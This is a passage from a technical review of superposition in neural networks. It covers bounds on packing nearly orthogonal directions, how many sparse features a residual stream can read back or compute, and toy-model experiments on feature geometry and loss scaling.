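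For widths like that, numerical optimisation works better. Luisto started from random unit vectors and moved them step by step, pushing each one away from the others and their opposites. The best set of 2,000 vectors in 768 dimensions had a largest cosine of 0.047, and the best set of 8,000 had 0.082. The union-bound formula gives fewer than 4 directions at 0.082. The Welch bound for 8,000 vectors is 0.034, so Luisto's largest cosine is about 2.4 times the lowest value that bound allows. At a tolerance of 0.1, the maximum number of directions in 768 dimensions is therefore known only to lie between 8,000 and 2 × 10³⁸.

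Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, ran a similar optimisation for widths from 32 to 4,096 and sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors. For random vectors, the best of 1,000 draws followed $N \approx e^{d\varepsilon^2/3.03}$, slightly better than the union bound. Optimised vectors followed

$$N \approx d\, e^{d\varepsilon^2/1.29}$$

with an average error of 8%. The factor *d* in front makes sense, because at zero tolerance the formula correctly gives an orthogonal basis.

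Guha then applied the results to Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, at a tolerance of 0.0645. The standard Johnson–Lindenstrauss constant gives 8 directions, the fit to random vectors gives 277, and a version of the optimised formula with four fitted constants gives 40 million. The last figure is unreliable because the simpler formula above gives 2.2 billion for the same inputs, even though both formulas fit the data closely, and because the largest set that Guha optimised had 32,000 vectors. Optimisation can show that a set exists but cannot rule out larger ones, so it does not support Guha's description of the estimate as an upper bound.

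Guha's choice of tolerance is also doubtful. Guha set it at the mean cosine between the model's token embeddings plus two standard deviations, and inferred from the 32,000-token vocabulary that training packs directions far more tightly than chance. But many pairs of embeddings exceed that threshold, and the figure of 277 applies only to sets in which no pair does. For random vectors at this width, the mean plus two standard deviations would be 0.031, less than half the model's value.

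*how much superposition is there*, a LessWrong post, argues that optimising the arrangement gains essentially nothing over random placement. The post measures each vector's largest overlap with any other and averages the results. For 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average is 0.14. Luisto's 8,000 optimised directions have no pair with an overlap above 0.082. Halving the number of random directions to match would barely lower their average, so optimisation clearly helps at this width.

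The post's claim does hold for the total squared overlap. For random vectors the expected total is *N*(*N* − 1)/*d*, and the minimum is *N*(*N* − *d*)/*d*. The random total is about 11% above the minimum with ten times as many directions as dimensions, and 0.1% above with a thousand times as many. Optimisation mostly removes the rare large overlaps.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on superposition usually cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to show that the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with dimension. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that any *n* points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped to a space of about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions so that every squared distance between them changes by a factor between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$. A common version of the proof uses a random projection to $8 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$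 dimensions.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is about compressing a given set of points and has to hold for the worst possible set, whereas in packing we can choose the vectors. Applying the lemma to an orthogonal basis of a much larger space does give a packing, but a poor one. Luisto found that for a width of 768 and a tolerance of about a third, the lemma guarantees only 13 directions. The union bound gives 1.8 billion. The derivation loses a factor of about four in the exponent because preserving distances to within ε only keeps cosines within about 2ε, and another factor of two from the constant 8.

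Larsen and Nelson proved that the lemma cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, even with nonlinear maps, for almost the whole useful range of ε. Their hard cases consist of the basis vectors and many sums of *k* basis vectors, each scaled by $1/\sqrt k$. Each scaled sum has a dot product of $1/\sqrt k$ with the basis vectors it contains and zero with the rest. A map that preserves distances well enough also preserves this gap, so the compressed points determine which basis vectors are in each sum. They then counted the possible collections of sums and showed that a space with too few dimensions cannot keep them all distinct.

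Their theorem does not limit how many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in a given number of dimensions. They note that for extremely small ε, constructions from error-correcting codes fit *n* such vectors into fewer dimensions than the lemma needs. The difficulty comes from sums of vectors, which the residual stream also holds.

### Billions of concepts in 12,000 dimensions

The exponential count reached a wide audience through the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, explain that GPT-3's 12,288-dimensional space could represent far more than 12,288 ideas if their directions need only be nearly perpendicular. The original video included a demonstration in which 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions appeared to have all their angles between 89° and 91°. According to a correction in the lesson, the code had mistakenly pushed a few pairs to cosines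 near ±1, where they were invisible on the plot. The Welch bound shows that the apparent result is impossible, because 100 dimensions hold at most 103 vectors at that tolerance. Among 10,000 vectors, some pair must be at least 5.7° away from a right angle.

The lesson quotes corrected figures from Nick Yoder, a viewer. By his figures, relaxing the minimum angle from 90° to 89° adds few vectors below about 250,000 dimensions. At 85°, a cosine of 0.087, GPT-3's residual stream can fit over 40 billion vectors and probably more than 10¹⁷. The 85° figures are sound, since the union bound alone gives 14 billion vectors and discarding the failing pairs raises this to about 5 × 10¹⁹.

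Yoder expanded the argument into an article, *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, which drew sharp criticism on Hacker News. One commenter, cgadski, objected that the article ignores the mathematics of spherical codes, which studies exactly this problem, and found that its key constant came from a misread graph. Depending on the graph's labelling, the measurement was for either 30,000 vectors in two dimensions or two vectors in 30,000 dimensions, but the article applied it to 10²⁰⁰ vectors. The criticism undermines the article's larger numbers, but its estimate of billions of concepts does not depend on that constant.

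Another commenter, yorwba, argued that the article accepts too much error, because a model must also keep track of which related vectors are closer to each other, and even small distortions can change that order. The number of directions that fit depends heavily on the tolerance. In 12,288 dimensions, the discarding argument guarantees a billion directions only for tolerances of about 0.06 or more. With 20 features active at once, the bound on interference that Garg and colleagues use would require a tolerance of 0.005, at which at most 17,736 directions fit.

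A set of billions of nearly orthogonal directions also conveys less information than its size suggests. As cgadski pointed out, such a set works like an alphabet for sending one symbol at a time over a noisy channel. In a vector of 12,288 numbers, picking one direction out of 40 billion conveys about 35 bits, and picking one out of 10¹⁷ about 56 bits.

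## Theory: how many features can be read back at once

Any two features in a nearly orthogonal set interfere little, but a reader picks up some interference from every other feature active on a token. If every overlap is at most 0.1 and every active feature has strength 1, fifty other features can shift a reading by as much as 5, five times the strength of the feature being read. Usually the overlaps have mixed signs, so their effects mostly cancel.

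### Noise from random directions

Suppose every feature has a random direction of length 1, *k* features are active with strength 1, and a component reads feature *i* along that feature's own direction. The reading is then the signal, which is 1 if feature *i* is active and 0 otherwise, plus the interference (or cross-talk), which is the sum of the cosines with the other active features' directions. Each cosine has mean zero and variance 1/*d*. The cosines are independent, so their variances add up to about *k*/*d*, and the typical size of the cross-talk is

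$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

With 50 active features, the noise is 0.26 at a width of 768, 0.11 at 4,096 and 0.055 at 16,384. Halving it requires four times the width.

The effect of that noise depends on the number of inactive features. Suppose a million features exist and a reader treats a feature as active when its reading is above 0.5.

| Width | Typical noise | Inactive features read as active, out of 1 million |
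|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.26 | 25,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 16,384 | 0.055 | practically none |

At a width of 768, each reading is off by only about a quarter, but that is enough to produce 25,000 false alarms alongside the 50 real features. These figures assume normally distributed noise. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, simulated smaller cases, with widths of 64 to 512 and 2 to 24 active features, and found that the normal approximation closely predicted the failure rate where failures were rare.

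If the strengths differ, the noise is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by √*d*. A single feature of strength 20 therefore adds as much noise as 400 features of strength 1. At a width of 4,096, adding one such feature to the other 50, each of strength 1, raises the noise from 0.11 to 0.33.

### Two features in one dimension

The earlier example of two on-off features in one dimension stores the number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Let each feature be on with probability *p*, independently of the other. A ReLU reader, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero, misses the first feature only when both are on. That happens with probability *p*², and the feature's variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of variance that the reader fails to explain is

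$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This reaches one half when *p* is 1/3.

The best linear reader explains a share of the variance of $f_1$ equal to the squared correlation between $f_1$ and *h*. If each feature has variance *v*, the covariance of $f_1$ and *h* is *v* and the variance of *h* is 2*v*, so the share is $v^2/(v \cdot 2v) = 1/2$ for every *p*. A linear reader that responds to *h* = +1 must respond equally and oppositely to *h* = −1, which occurs when only the second feature is on.

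The one half is a special case of a general limit. Shi and colleagues show that if *N* features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear map explains at most *d*/*N* of their total variance. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.4%.

This is consistent with a noise level of only 0.11 because each feature is rarely active. If 50 of a million features are active at a time, each one is active on 1 token in 20,000 and has a variance of 0.00005, while the noise has a variance of 0.012 and is present on every token. A linear reader lets all of the noise through, but a neuron with a suitable threshold outputs zero on nearly all the tokens where its feature is inactive.

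If a neuron subtracts a threshold of 0.64 from its reading, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.36 on average. The neuron's output weights can scale this back up to 1, but they also scale up the noise, from 0.11 to about 0.31. The output then reliably shows that the feature is present, but only roughly how strong it is.

### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, have pairwise cosines of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength *t* > 0, the three readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact at any strength. The overlaps don't need to be small here because they are negative.

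If two features are active with strength 1, each reads as 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. No single feature produces the resulting vector, so a more sophisticated reader could still detect that two are active. If all three are active with equal strength, their contributions sum to zero. The vector is then the same as when no feature is active, so no reader can distinguish the two cases.

A better readout can fix the half-strength readings, but only a different arrangement of the features or more dimensions can separate states that coincide.

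### Every combination or a typical one

How much width *N* features need depends on whether the reader must succeed on every combination of *k* active features or only on typical ones. Garg and colleagues studied the stricter requirement. They looked for the smallest width at which one linear map reads all features to within ε, whichever *k* of them are active. Random directions meet it at a width of

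$$d = \frac{4k^2 \ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

because every overlap is then below ε/*k*. For 50 active features out of a million and an error of 0.5, the width is about 550,000, more than 30 times that of Llama 3 405B.

Garg and colleagues also proved that the width must grow at least like $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{N}{k}$, so no choice of directions does much better. Their proof uses the table of products between reading and stored directions, which has rank at most *d* and values near 1 on its diagonal. A theorem by Alon shows that if the rank is too low, the table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Applying this to every group of about *N*/(4*k*) features shows that each group contains a pair whose overlap exceeds ε/*k* in absolute value. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are enough such pairs for some reading direction to overlap this much with at least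 2*k* features. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same sign, so when those *k* features are active together, the reading is off by more than ε.

This bound also applies to neurons with a threshold. Adding a constant to a linear reading and applying an increasing function preserves the order of the readings, so if a neuron's output separates active from inactive cases, its linear reading already does. This argument does not cover gated neurons, which multiply two readings.

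This bound comes from unusual combinations of features. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 that overlap most with a given reader have an average cosine of about 0.065 with it, so together they shift the reading by about 3.2. Fifty features picked without regard to the reader shift it by about 0.11.

Vompa analysed the typical case by assuming that the directions are random and independent of which features are active. The width then needs to grow only like *k* log *N*. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found the exact transition for readers with a threshold:

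$$d = k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln (N-k)}\right)^2$$

As *k* and *N*/*k* grow, readers at widths well above this one get every feature right with probability approaching 1, while those at widths well below it almost always get at least one wrong. For 50 active features out of a million, the formula gives a width of about 3,200. At a width of 4,096, with the threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.64 to allow for the many inactive features, the normal approximation predicts that all million features are read correctly on about 97% of tokens.

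### Solving for all the features together

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies methods that estimate all the features jointly. One such method, basis pursuit, finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed vector. With suitable directions, it recovers every combination of *k* features exactly at a width of order *k* log(*N*/*k*). Because joint estimation also solves for the features that cause cross-talk, it can separate cross-talk from signal, which a single dot product cannot do.

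| Reader | Must succeed on | Width | For *k* = 50, *N* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, error below 0.5 | Every combination | 4*k*² ln *N* / ε² is enough | 550,000 |
| One linear map with a threshold | Typical combinations | Li and colleagues' formula above | 3,200 |
| Basis pursuit, no other noise | Typical combinations | 2*k* ln(*N*/*k*) | 990 |

In this example, no longer requiring every combination to succeed reduces the required width about 170-fold. Moving from thresholded dot products to basis pursuit reduces it only by a further factor of about three. The *k*² requirement is therefore much stricter than a language model needs, since training minimises average error over text, which allows rare failures.

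A neuron applies a threshold to a linear map, but an attention head's value matrix is linear with no threshold, so cross-talk passes into whatever the head copies to another token. The head also scores tokens by multiplying two linear readings, and the softmax suppresses tokens with low scores. This works like a soft threshold on tokens but not on features. No single head or neuron can carry out basis pursuit, which needs many rounds of estimating and correcting.

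Several layers in sequence could decode features iteratively. One layer can read the strongest features and subtract them, so that later layers read the weaker ones with less noise. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run iterative decoders of this kind, but says it is unknown how much language models do this.

Vompa also compared one-step and iterative decoders on activations from the language model Qwen3-4B. The decoders were sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each could use 32 directions per token. Replacing the activations with the one-step decoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100, from 1.983. A 32-step method that repeatedly picks a direction and subtracts it raised the loss by only 0.041, but a 16-step version of another iterative method raised it by 0.132. Iteration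 can therefore recover more from these activations, though not with every method, and the test does not show whether the model's own layers iterate.

### Do trained models meet the assumptions?

The favourable results assume random directions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, tested this assumption on 40 released matrices, 24 of directions from sparse autoencoders and 16 of output weights from MLP layers. For each matrix, they computed the smallest average squared cross-talk that any linear reader could achieve and compared it with the value for a random matrix of the same shape. All 40 had more cross-talk than their random counterparts. They were between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum, while the random matrices were at most 0.05% above it.

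Having 20% more squared cross-talk raises typical noise by only about 10%, from 0.11 to 0.12 in the running example. The trained and random matrices differ more in their worst cases. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before some feature has a combination that no linear threshold can classify correctly. The trained matrices reached that point at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than the random ones.

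The excess seems to come from what the model has learned. EleutherAI, a research group, trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised copy of a small language model, and these came within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers compared. But an autoencoder's directions only estimate a model's features, so the evidence about the features is indirect.

The results for typical combinations also assume that features are active independently of how their directions overlap. This assumption fails for text, because related features occur together. If "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, each raises the reading of the other, which helps when both apply. In "Christmas in July", the same overlap wrongly raises the reading of "December". Correlation can therefore make the typical noise smaller or larger than √(*k*/*d*).

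Every result above about reading also assumes that features are directions and that the stream is their sum, so the theorems cover only features that fit this description. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of this idea, that networks represent all their features this way, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. After reviewing the studies on both sides, it concludes that not all features fit.

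Finally, the theorems take *k* as given. The 32 directions per token in Vompa's experiment were a setting of the autoencoder, not a measurement of how many features were active in the model.

### How many states the stream can hold

Counting distinguishable states gives a limit that holds for any reader and any arrangement. If each coordinate lies between −*R* and *R*, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, then *d* coordinates have at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^d$ distinguishable states. As Shi and colleagues note, recovering one of *M* messages therefore requires

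$$\log_2 M \le d \log_2(1 + 2R/\delta)$$

With *R* = 1 and δ = 0.01, each coordinate carries at most 7.7 bits, so a 768-dimensional stream carries at most about 5,900. Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes about 780 bits, and using 7 bits for the strength of each one adds 350, for a total of less than a fifth of the limit. Interference, rather than a lack of capacity, therefore caused the 25,000 false alarms that the same stream produced in the linear example.

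Without a limit on precision, width alone imposes almost none. Li and colleagues describe an arrangement that stores any *k* active features in 2*k* numbers, however large *N* is. It gives each feature a whole number, forms the polynomial that is the product of $(y - l)^2$ over the active features *l*, and stores the coefficients. If features 2 and 5 are active, the polynomial is

$$(y-2)^2(y-5)^2 = y^4 - 14y^3 + 69y^2 - 140y + 100$$

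and the stored numbers are −14, 69, −140 and 100. To check feature 5, a reader sets *y* = 5 and gets 0, which means active. For feature 3 it gets 4, which means inactive. This check is a linear reading with a threshold, and it works for every combination.

The residual stream cannot use this scheme, because the coefficients for features 2 and 5 together are not the sum of the coefficients for each alone. The coefficients also become enormous. With 50 active features whose indices are near a million, the last coefficient is around 10⁶⁰⁰, and the readout must still distinguish 0 from 1.

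### Computing takes more room than storing

Layers also have to compute new features from the ones they read, and this can require a wider stream. Take a neuron that should fire only when two particular features are both active. It adds their two readings, which gives about 2 if both are on and 1 if only one is. The threshold must separate the smallest sum for two active features from the largest sum for one. Li and colleagues found that if such neurons exist for every pair, getting all of them right takes a width of

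$$d = k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln (N-k)}\right)^2$$

For 50 active features out of a million, this is about 9,300, compared with 3,200 for detecting the features one by one.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived their √(*N* log *N*) bound on the width needed for computing by counting bits. The network's weights encode a list of *N* input pairs to check. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain on the order of *N* log *N* bits to tell all the possible lists apart. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with *n* × *n* weights of fixed precision, has on the order of *n*² bits, which gives the bound on *n*. So *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* such outputs, although *n* dimensions can store exponentially many features. The bound still holds if the network gets a fixed share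 of the inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half.

An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights, which hold 75 million bits at 16 bits each. By the counting argument, that is enough to specify a list of at most about 3.7 million pairs.

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the bound. It assigns each output a random subset of the neurons, and both inputs of that output's pair send their signal to this subset. Each neuron in the subset subtracts 1, so it is positive only when both inputs are on. Averaging over the subset reduces the noise from other pairs that share some of the neurons, and a second threshold removes the rest. The network needs a width of order √*N* log *N*. In later work, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found the same mechanism in small networks trained in the usual way.

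The construction works best when very few inputs are active. The main version allows two active inputs, and allowing *v* multiplies the resources it needs by about *v*·2ᵛ·log *N*. With 50 active features, 2ᵛ alone is about 10¹⁵, so the construction does not show that a language model could reach the bound with a realistic number of active features.

The lower bound also depends on conditions that trained models need not meet. It counts lists in different orders as different tasks, but in a trained model the later layers adapt to whatever order the earlier ones use. Adler and Shavit can prove only a weaker bound when any order is acceptable. The lower bound also assumes a network design that can handle every possible list. Shi and colleagues contrast it with a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) for one fixed task, detecting all pairs among *m* inputs that are themselves in superposition.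 The width of that construction grows only like √*m*, apart from logarithmic factors, which is roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, infers from Adler and Shavit's gap that models probably face strong pressure to compress computation into as few neurons as possible. In a transformer, that pressure depends on both the number of neurons and the width of the residual stream. With the number of neurons fixed, doubling the width doubles the number of weights per neuron, and so doubles the bits available to specify what the layer computes.

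## Toy models trained through a narrow layer

The results on reading features back assume that somebody chose the directions or drew them at random. In a language model, training sets the directions and determines which features get one. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers study this process in small networks trained on artificial data generated from known features.

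### The network

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass *N* numbers through a layer of only *d* numbers and recover them on the other side. Each input number $x_i$ stands for one feature. It is zero with some probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A *d* × *N* matrix *W* compresses the input to $h = Wx$, and the same matrix, transposed, reads it back:

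$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The model stores and reads feature *i* along the direction $w_i$, which is column *i* of *W*, and *b* holds one constant per feature. Training minimises the sum of $I_i(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts.

Like the residual stream, the narrow layer has no preferred axes, because rotating *W* leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged. But the toy model is trained to reconstruct every feature at once, while a neuron in a transformer needs only the few features it responds to.

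Without the ReLU, the network behaves like principal component analysis. Given 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions, it stores the 5 most important features at right angles and drops the other 15, no matter how rarely the features are active. With the ReLU, it does the same if all features are always active. As the features become sparser, it stores more than 5, and the less important features begin to share dimensions before the most important ones do.

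The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile because it removes negative interference, as in the example of two features in one dimension. A slightly negative $b_i$ also removes small positive interference, though it lowers output *i* when feature *i* is active. The remaining errors come mainly from features that are active together.

### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared three settings of the weights: (1, 0) keeps only the first feature, (0, 1) keeps only the second, and (1, −1) stores both in opposite directions. Let each feature be active with probability *p*, independently, and let their importances be 1 and *I*. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs that feature's mean, the loss is the feature's variance times its importance, $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it stores both in opposite directions, the loss is zero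 unless both features are active. In that case each output is off by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the expected loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$.

When the two features are equally important, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping one if *p* is below 4/7. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, *p* must be below 0.16. At such a boundary the best weights jump from one arrangement to another, and the trained networks showed the same abrupt change. The three candidates don't include every possible solution. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for the version without constants, in which two important and frequently active features share nearly the same direction, so the network stores something close to their sum.

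Varying how often features are active has a similar effect to varying their importance. Five identical features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they instead made that feature rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

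### The shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, but the number stayed level for a while at one and again at two features per dimension. The features had split into small groups, each forming a regular or nearly regular shape in its own subspace, at right angles to the other groups' subspaces.

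| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Features in different groups never interfere. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to this network. Even the densest of these shapes holds fewer than three features per dimension, far below the exponential numbers that geometry permits.

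Sharing also makes the networks more vulnerable to small, targeted changes in the input, an effect that the average loss doesn't show. Elhage and colleagues made changes of at most a tenth of the average input's length and aimed them at the overlaps. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

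### Fractions of a dimension

The last column of the table is an instance of a quantity that applies to any arrangement. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it capacity and define it for feature *i* as

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{|w_i|^4 + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $|w_i|$ is the length of $w_i$, and the sum runs over the other features. A feature at right angles to all others has $C_i = 1$, each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions has $C_i = 1/2$, and a dropped feature counts as 0.

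These fractions add up to at most *d*. The dot products form an *N* × *N* matrix $G = W^\top W$. Scaling row *i* to length 1 gives a vector $u_i$, and $C_i$ is the square of its *i*-th coordinate. Since $G$ has rank at most *d*, its rows lie in a subspace of at most *d* dimensions. If *P* is the orthogonal projection matrix onto this subspace, no unit vector in the subspace can have a squared *i*-th coordinate above $P_{ii}$, so $C_i \le P_{ii}$. The diagonal entries of *P* add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most *d*.

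The total reaches *d* only if the features fall into groups in mutually orthogonal subspaces, with each group spread evenly over its own subspace, as the regular shapes are. A thousand random directions in 100 dimensions come close, with about 0.09 of a dimension each, or 91 in total. When features far outnumber dimensions, nearly any spread-out arrangement gives a total close to *d*, so such a total is weak evidence of overload.

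A feature with a small fraction can still be readable. Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, $C_i$ is the share of feature *i*'s variance that a linear reading along $w_i$ explains. Each member of an opposite pair gets 1/2, which was also the limit for the best linear reader in the one-dimensional example, but a ReLU reader recovered 99% there.

The fractions are more useful for explaining which features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues treat the *d* dimensions as a fixed amount of capacity that training divides among features. In the best division, a little more capacity lowers the loss equally for every feature that holds a fraction of a dimension, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets its own dimension if, even with a full one, extra capacity would lower the loss by more than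 this common rate, and it gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss by less. Features share only if returns diminish, meaning that the first half of a dimension lowers the loss more than the second.

They worked this out exactly for a network with squared activations, trained to output a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$. In this network, returns diminish only if the kurtosis *K* of the features (the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance) exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution. Sparse features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability *p* and its active values are uniform between −*a* and *a*, its kurtosis is 9/(5*p*), so sharing becomes possible when *p* is below 0.6. If the common rate corresponds to a weight λ, features with $v_i$ above λ get a full dimension, those below 2λ/(*K* − 1) get none, and those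 in between share. For *p* = 0.05, the lower limit is about λ/17, so features share dimensions over a 17-fold range of importance.

The shared features in this network form one large group rather than many small shapes. So the shapes depend on the activation function and the task, but both networks divide features into dedicated, shared and dropped ones.

### Features that occur together

The features so far were independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always appear together. The networks stored these features at right angles when there was room, side by side when there was less, and only as a sum when there was less still. When features never appeared together, the networks stored them in opposite directions.

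*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial data with text. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding common function words. Each input is a list of ones and zeros marking which of these words appear in a passage. The network is the same as before, and the true features are still known, but they now have the correlations of real language.

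Interference can help when features are correlated. Suppose two words always appear together, and a one-dimensional network stores both along the same direction with length $1/\sqrt2$. When the words appear, each word's reading is 1/2 from the word itself plus 1/2 from interference by the other, which gives the correct value of 1. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if the words had separate directions of length 1. In general, the best linear projection onto *d* dimensions has squared weights that add up to *d*, while the sum is about *N* if all *N* features are stored at length 1. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, should therefore favour the shared arrangement.

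The trained networks behaved this way. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters, which weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months of the year formed a circle, in the order in which they tend to appear together in text, and a purely linear reader recovered 98% of their variance. Words associated with the Beatles showed the effect most directly. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input. In passages that contained the word, the surrounding words supplied much of the value read out for it, and the reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81% of these passages. A negative constant and the ReLU suppressed false positives in similar passages without the word.

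The same network can combine both methods. At 800 dimensions, a linear reader could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear reader. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each method dominates, and they tested only networks that use the same matrix to store and read.

Prieto and colleagues also found shapes that have nothing to do with shared dimensions. A network trained to say in which direction one US city lies from another learned a map of the 1,000 largest cities, with their coordinates stored in two directions. Removing everything outside those two directions lowered accuracy only from 98% to 93%, while removing the two directions lowered it to 22%. The network stores 1,000 features in a small space if each city counts as one, but if the features are longitude and latitude, it stores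 only two and doesn't need superposition.

### Loss at different widths

These experiments show which features a network keeps at a given width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the network of Elhage and colleagues at many widths to learn how much a wider layer helps. They wanted to explain why a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law.

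All features had the same importance but different frequencies. Liu and colleagues numbered them from most to least frequent and used one of several formulas to set the probability $p_i$ that feature *i* is active. The strength of an active feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and on average one feature was active per input. The largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

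They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrank the directions of rare features to nothing and left roughly as many features as dimensions, which they call weak superposition. For strong superposition they reversed the term, so that it pulled every direction towards length 1 and the network kept all its features. Weight decay affected the words of Prieto and colleagues differently because those features were correlated. Independent features cannot support one another, so the main way to reduce the size of the weights is to drop features.

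Under weak superposition, the loss is simply the cost of the dropped features. If the network stores the *r* most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest,

$$\text{loss} = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=r+1}^{N} p_i$$

where 4/3 is the mean square of an active feature's strength. The measured losses matched this closely. The effect of width then depends entirely on how frequent the rare features are. If $p_i$ falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ with α above 1, and *N* is much larger than *r* = *d*, the sum falls as $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only about 13%. Other frequency formulas gave no power law at all.

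Under strong superposition, the losses were lower, and they fell approximately as 1/*d* whichever formula set the frequencies.

| Frequency of feature *i* proportional to | Weak superposition | Strong superposition: fitted exponent of 1/*d* |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-i/400}$ | no power law | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| $i^{-1.2}$ | power law, exponent depends on α | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| $N - i$ | no power law | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

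### Why the loss falls as 1/width

If only feature *j* is active, with strength *v*, output *i* should be zero but receives $v(w_i \cdot w_j) + b_i$, so its squared error is on the order of $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. By the Welch bound, the mean squared overlap $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ cannot be much below 1/*d* when there are many more directions than dimensions. The trained networks came close to this minimum for their most frequent features.

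The constants $b_i$ do not change the exponent. To cut off interference they have to be about as large as a typical overlap, $1/\sqrt d$, which lowers the output of the active feature by a similar amount, so the squared error is again of order $1/d$. The frequencies determine how much each error counts, so they change the constant in front of $1/d$ but not the exponent.

The argument works only if all the overlaps are small, but Liu and colleagues found that only the most frequent features, about $d^2/2$ of them, had directions longer than 1 and overlaps near the minimum. That number is close to the largest possible size of an equal-angle set. The remaining features had large overlaps. If the error from those features is proportional to their total frequency, it should fall as $d^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$, so it stayed near 1 until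 $\alpha$ reached about 1.5.

This rule is surprising because the slower-falling of two terms eventually dominates their sum, so the exponent should be the smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever arrangement makes the loss fall faster, but they present the rule as an observation and have not solved the model. This conflict does not arise when $d^2/2$ exceeds the number of features. In networks that met this condition, the exponent was still about 1 for α below 1.5.

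### How wide is wide enough to keep every feature

Liu and colleagues imposed strong superposition through the training procedure. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, let it depend on the data, using 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. At small widths, the model stored some features along directions of similar length and gave the rest directions of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. There were always more stored features than dimensions. Their number grew with the width *d* until, at a critical width, the model stored every feature. Above that width, the loss fell as about 1/*d*.

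The critical width follows from comparing two costs, each summed over all features. Storing nothing costs 4*k*/3, where *k* is the average number of active features. Storing everything costs, at widths well above the critical one,

$$\frac{2k^2}{3d}\ln\frac{N}{k}$$

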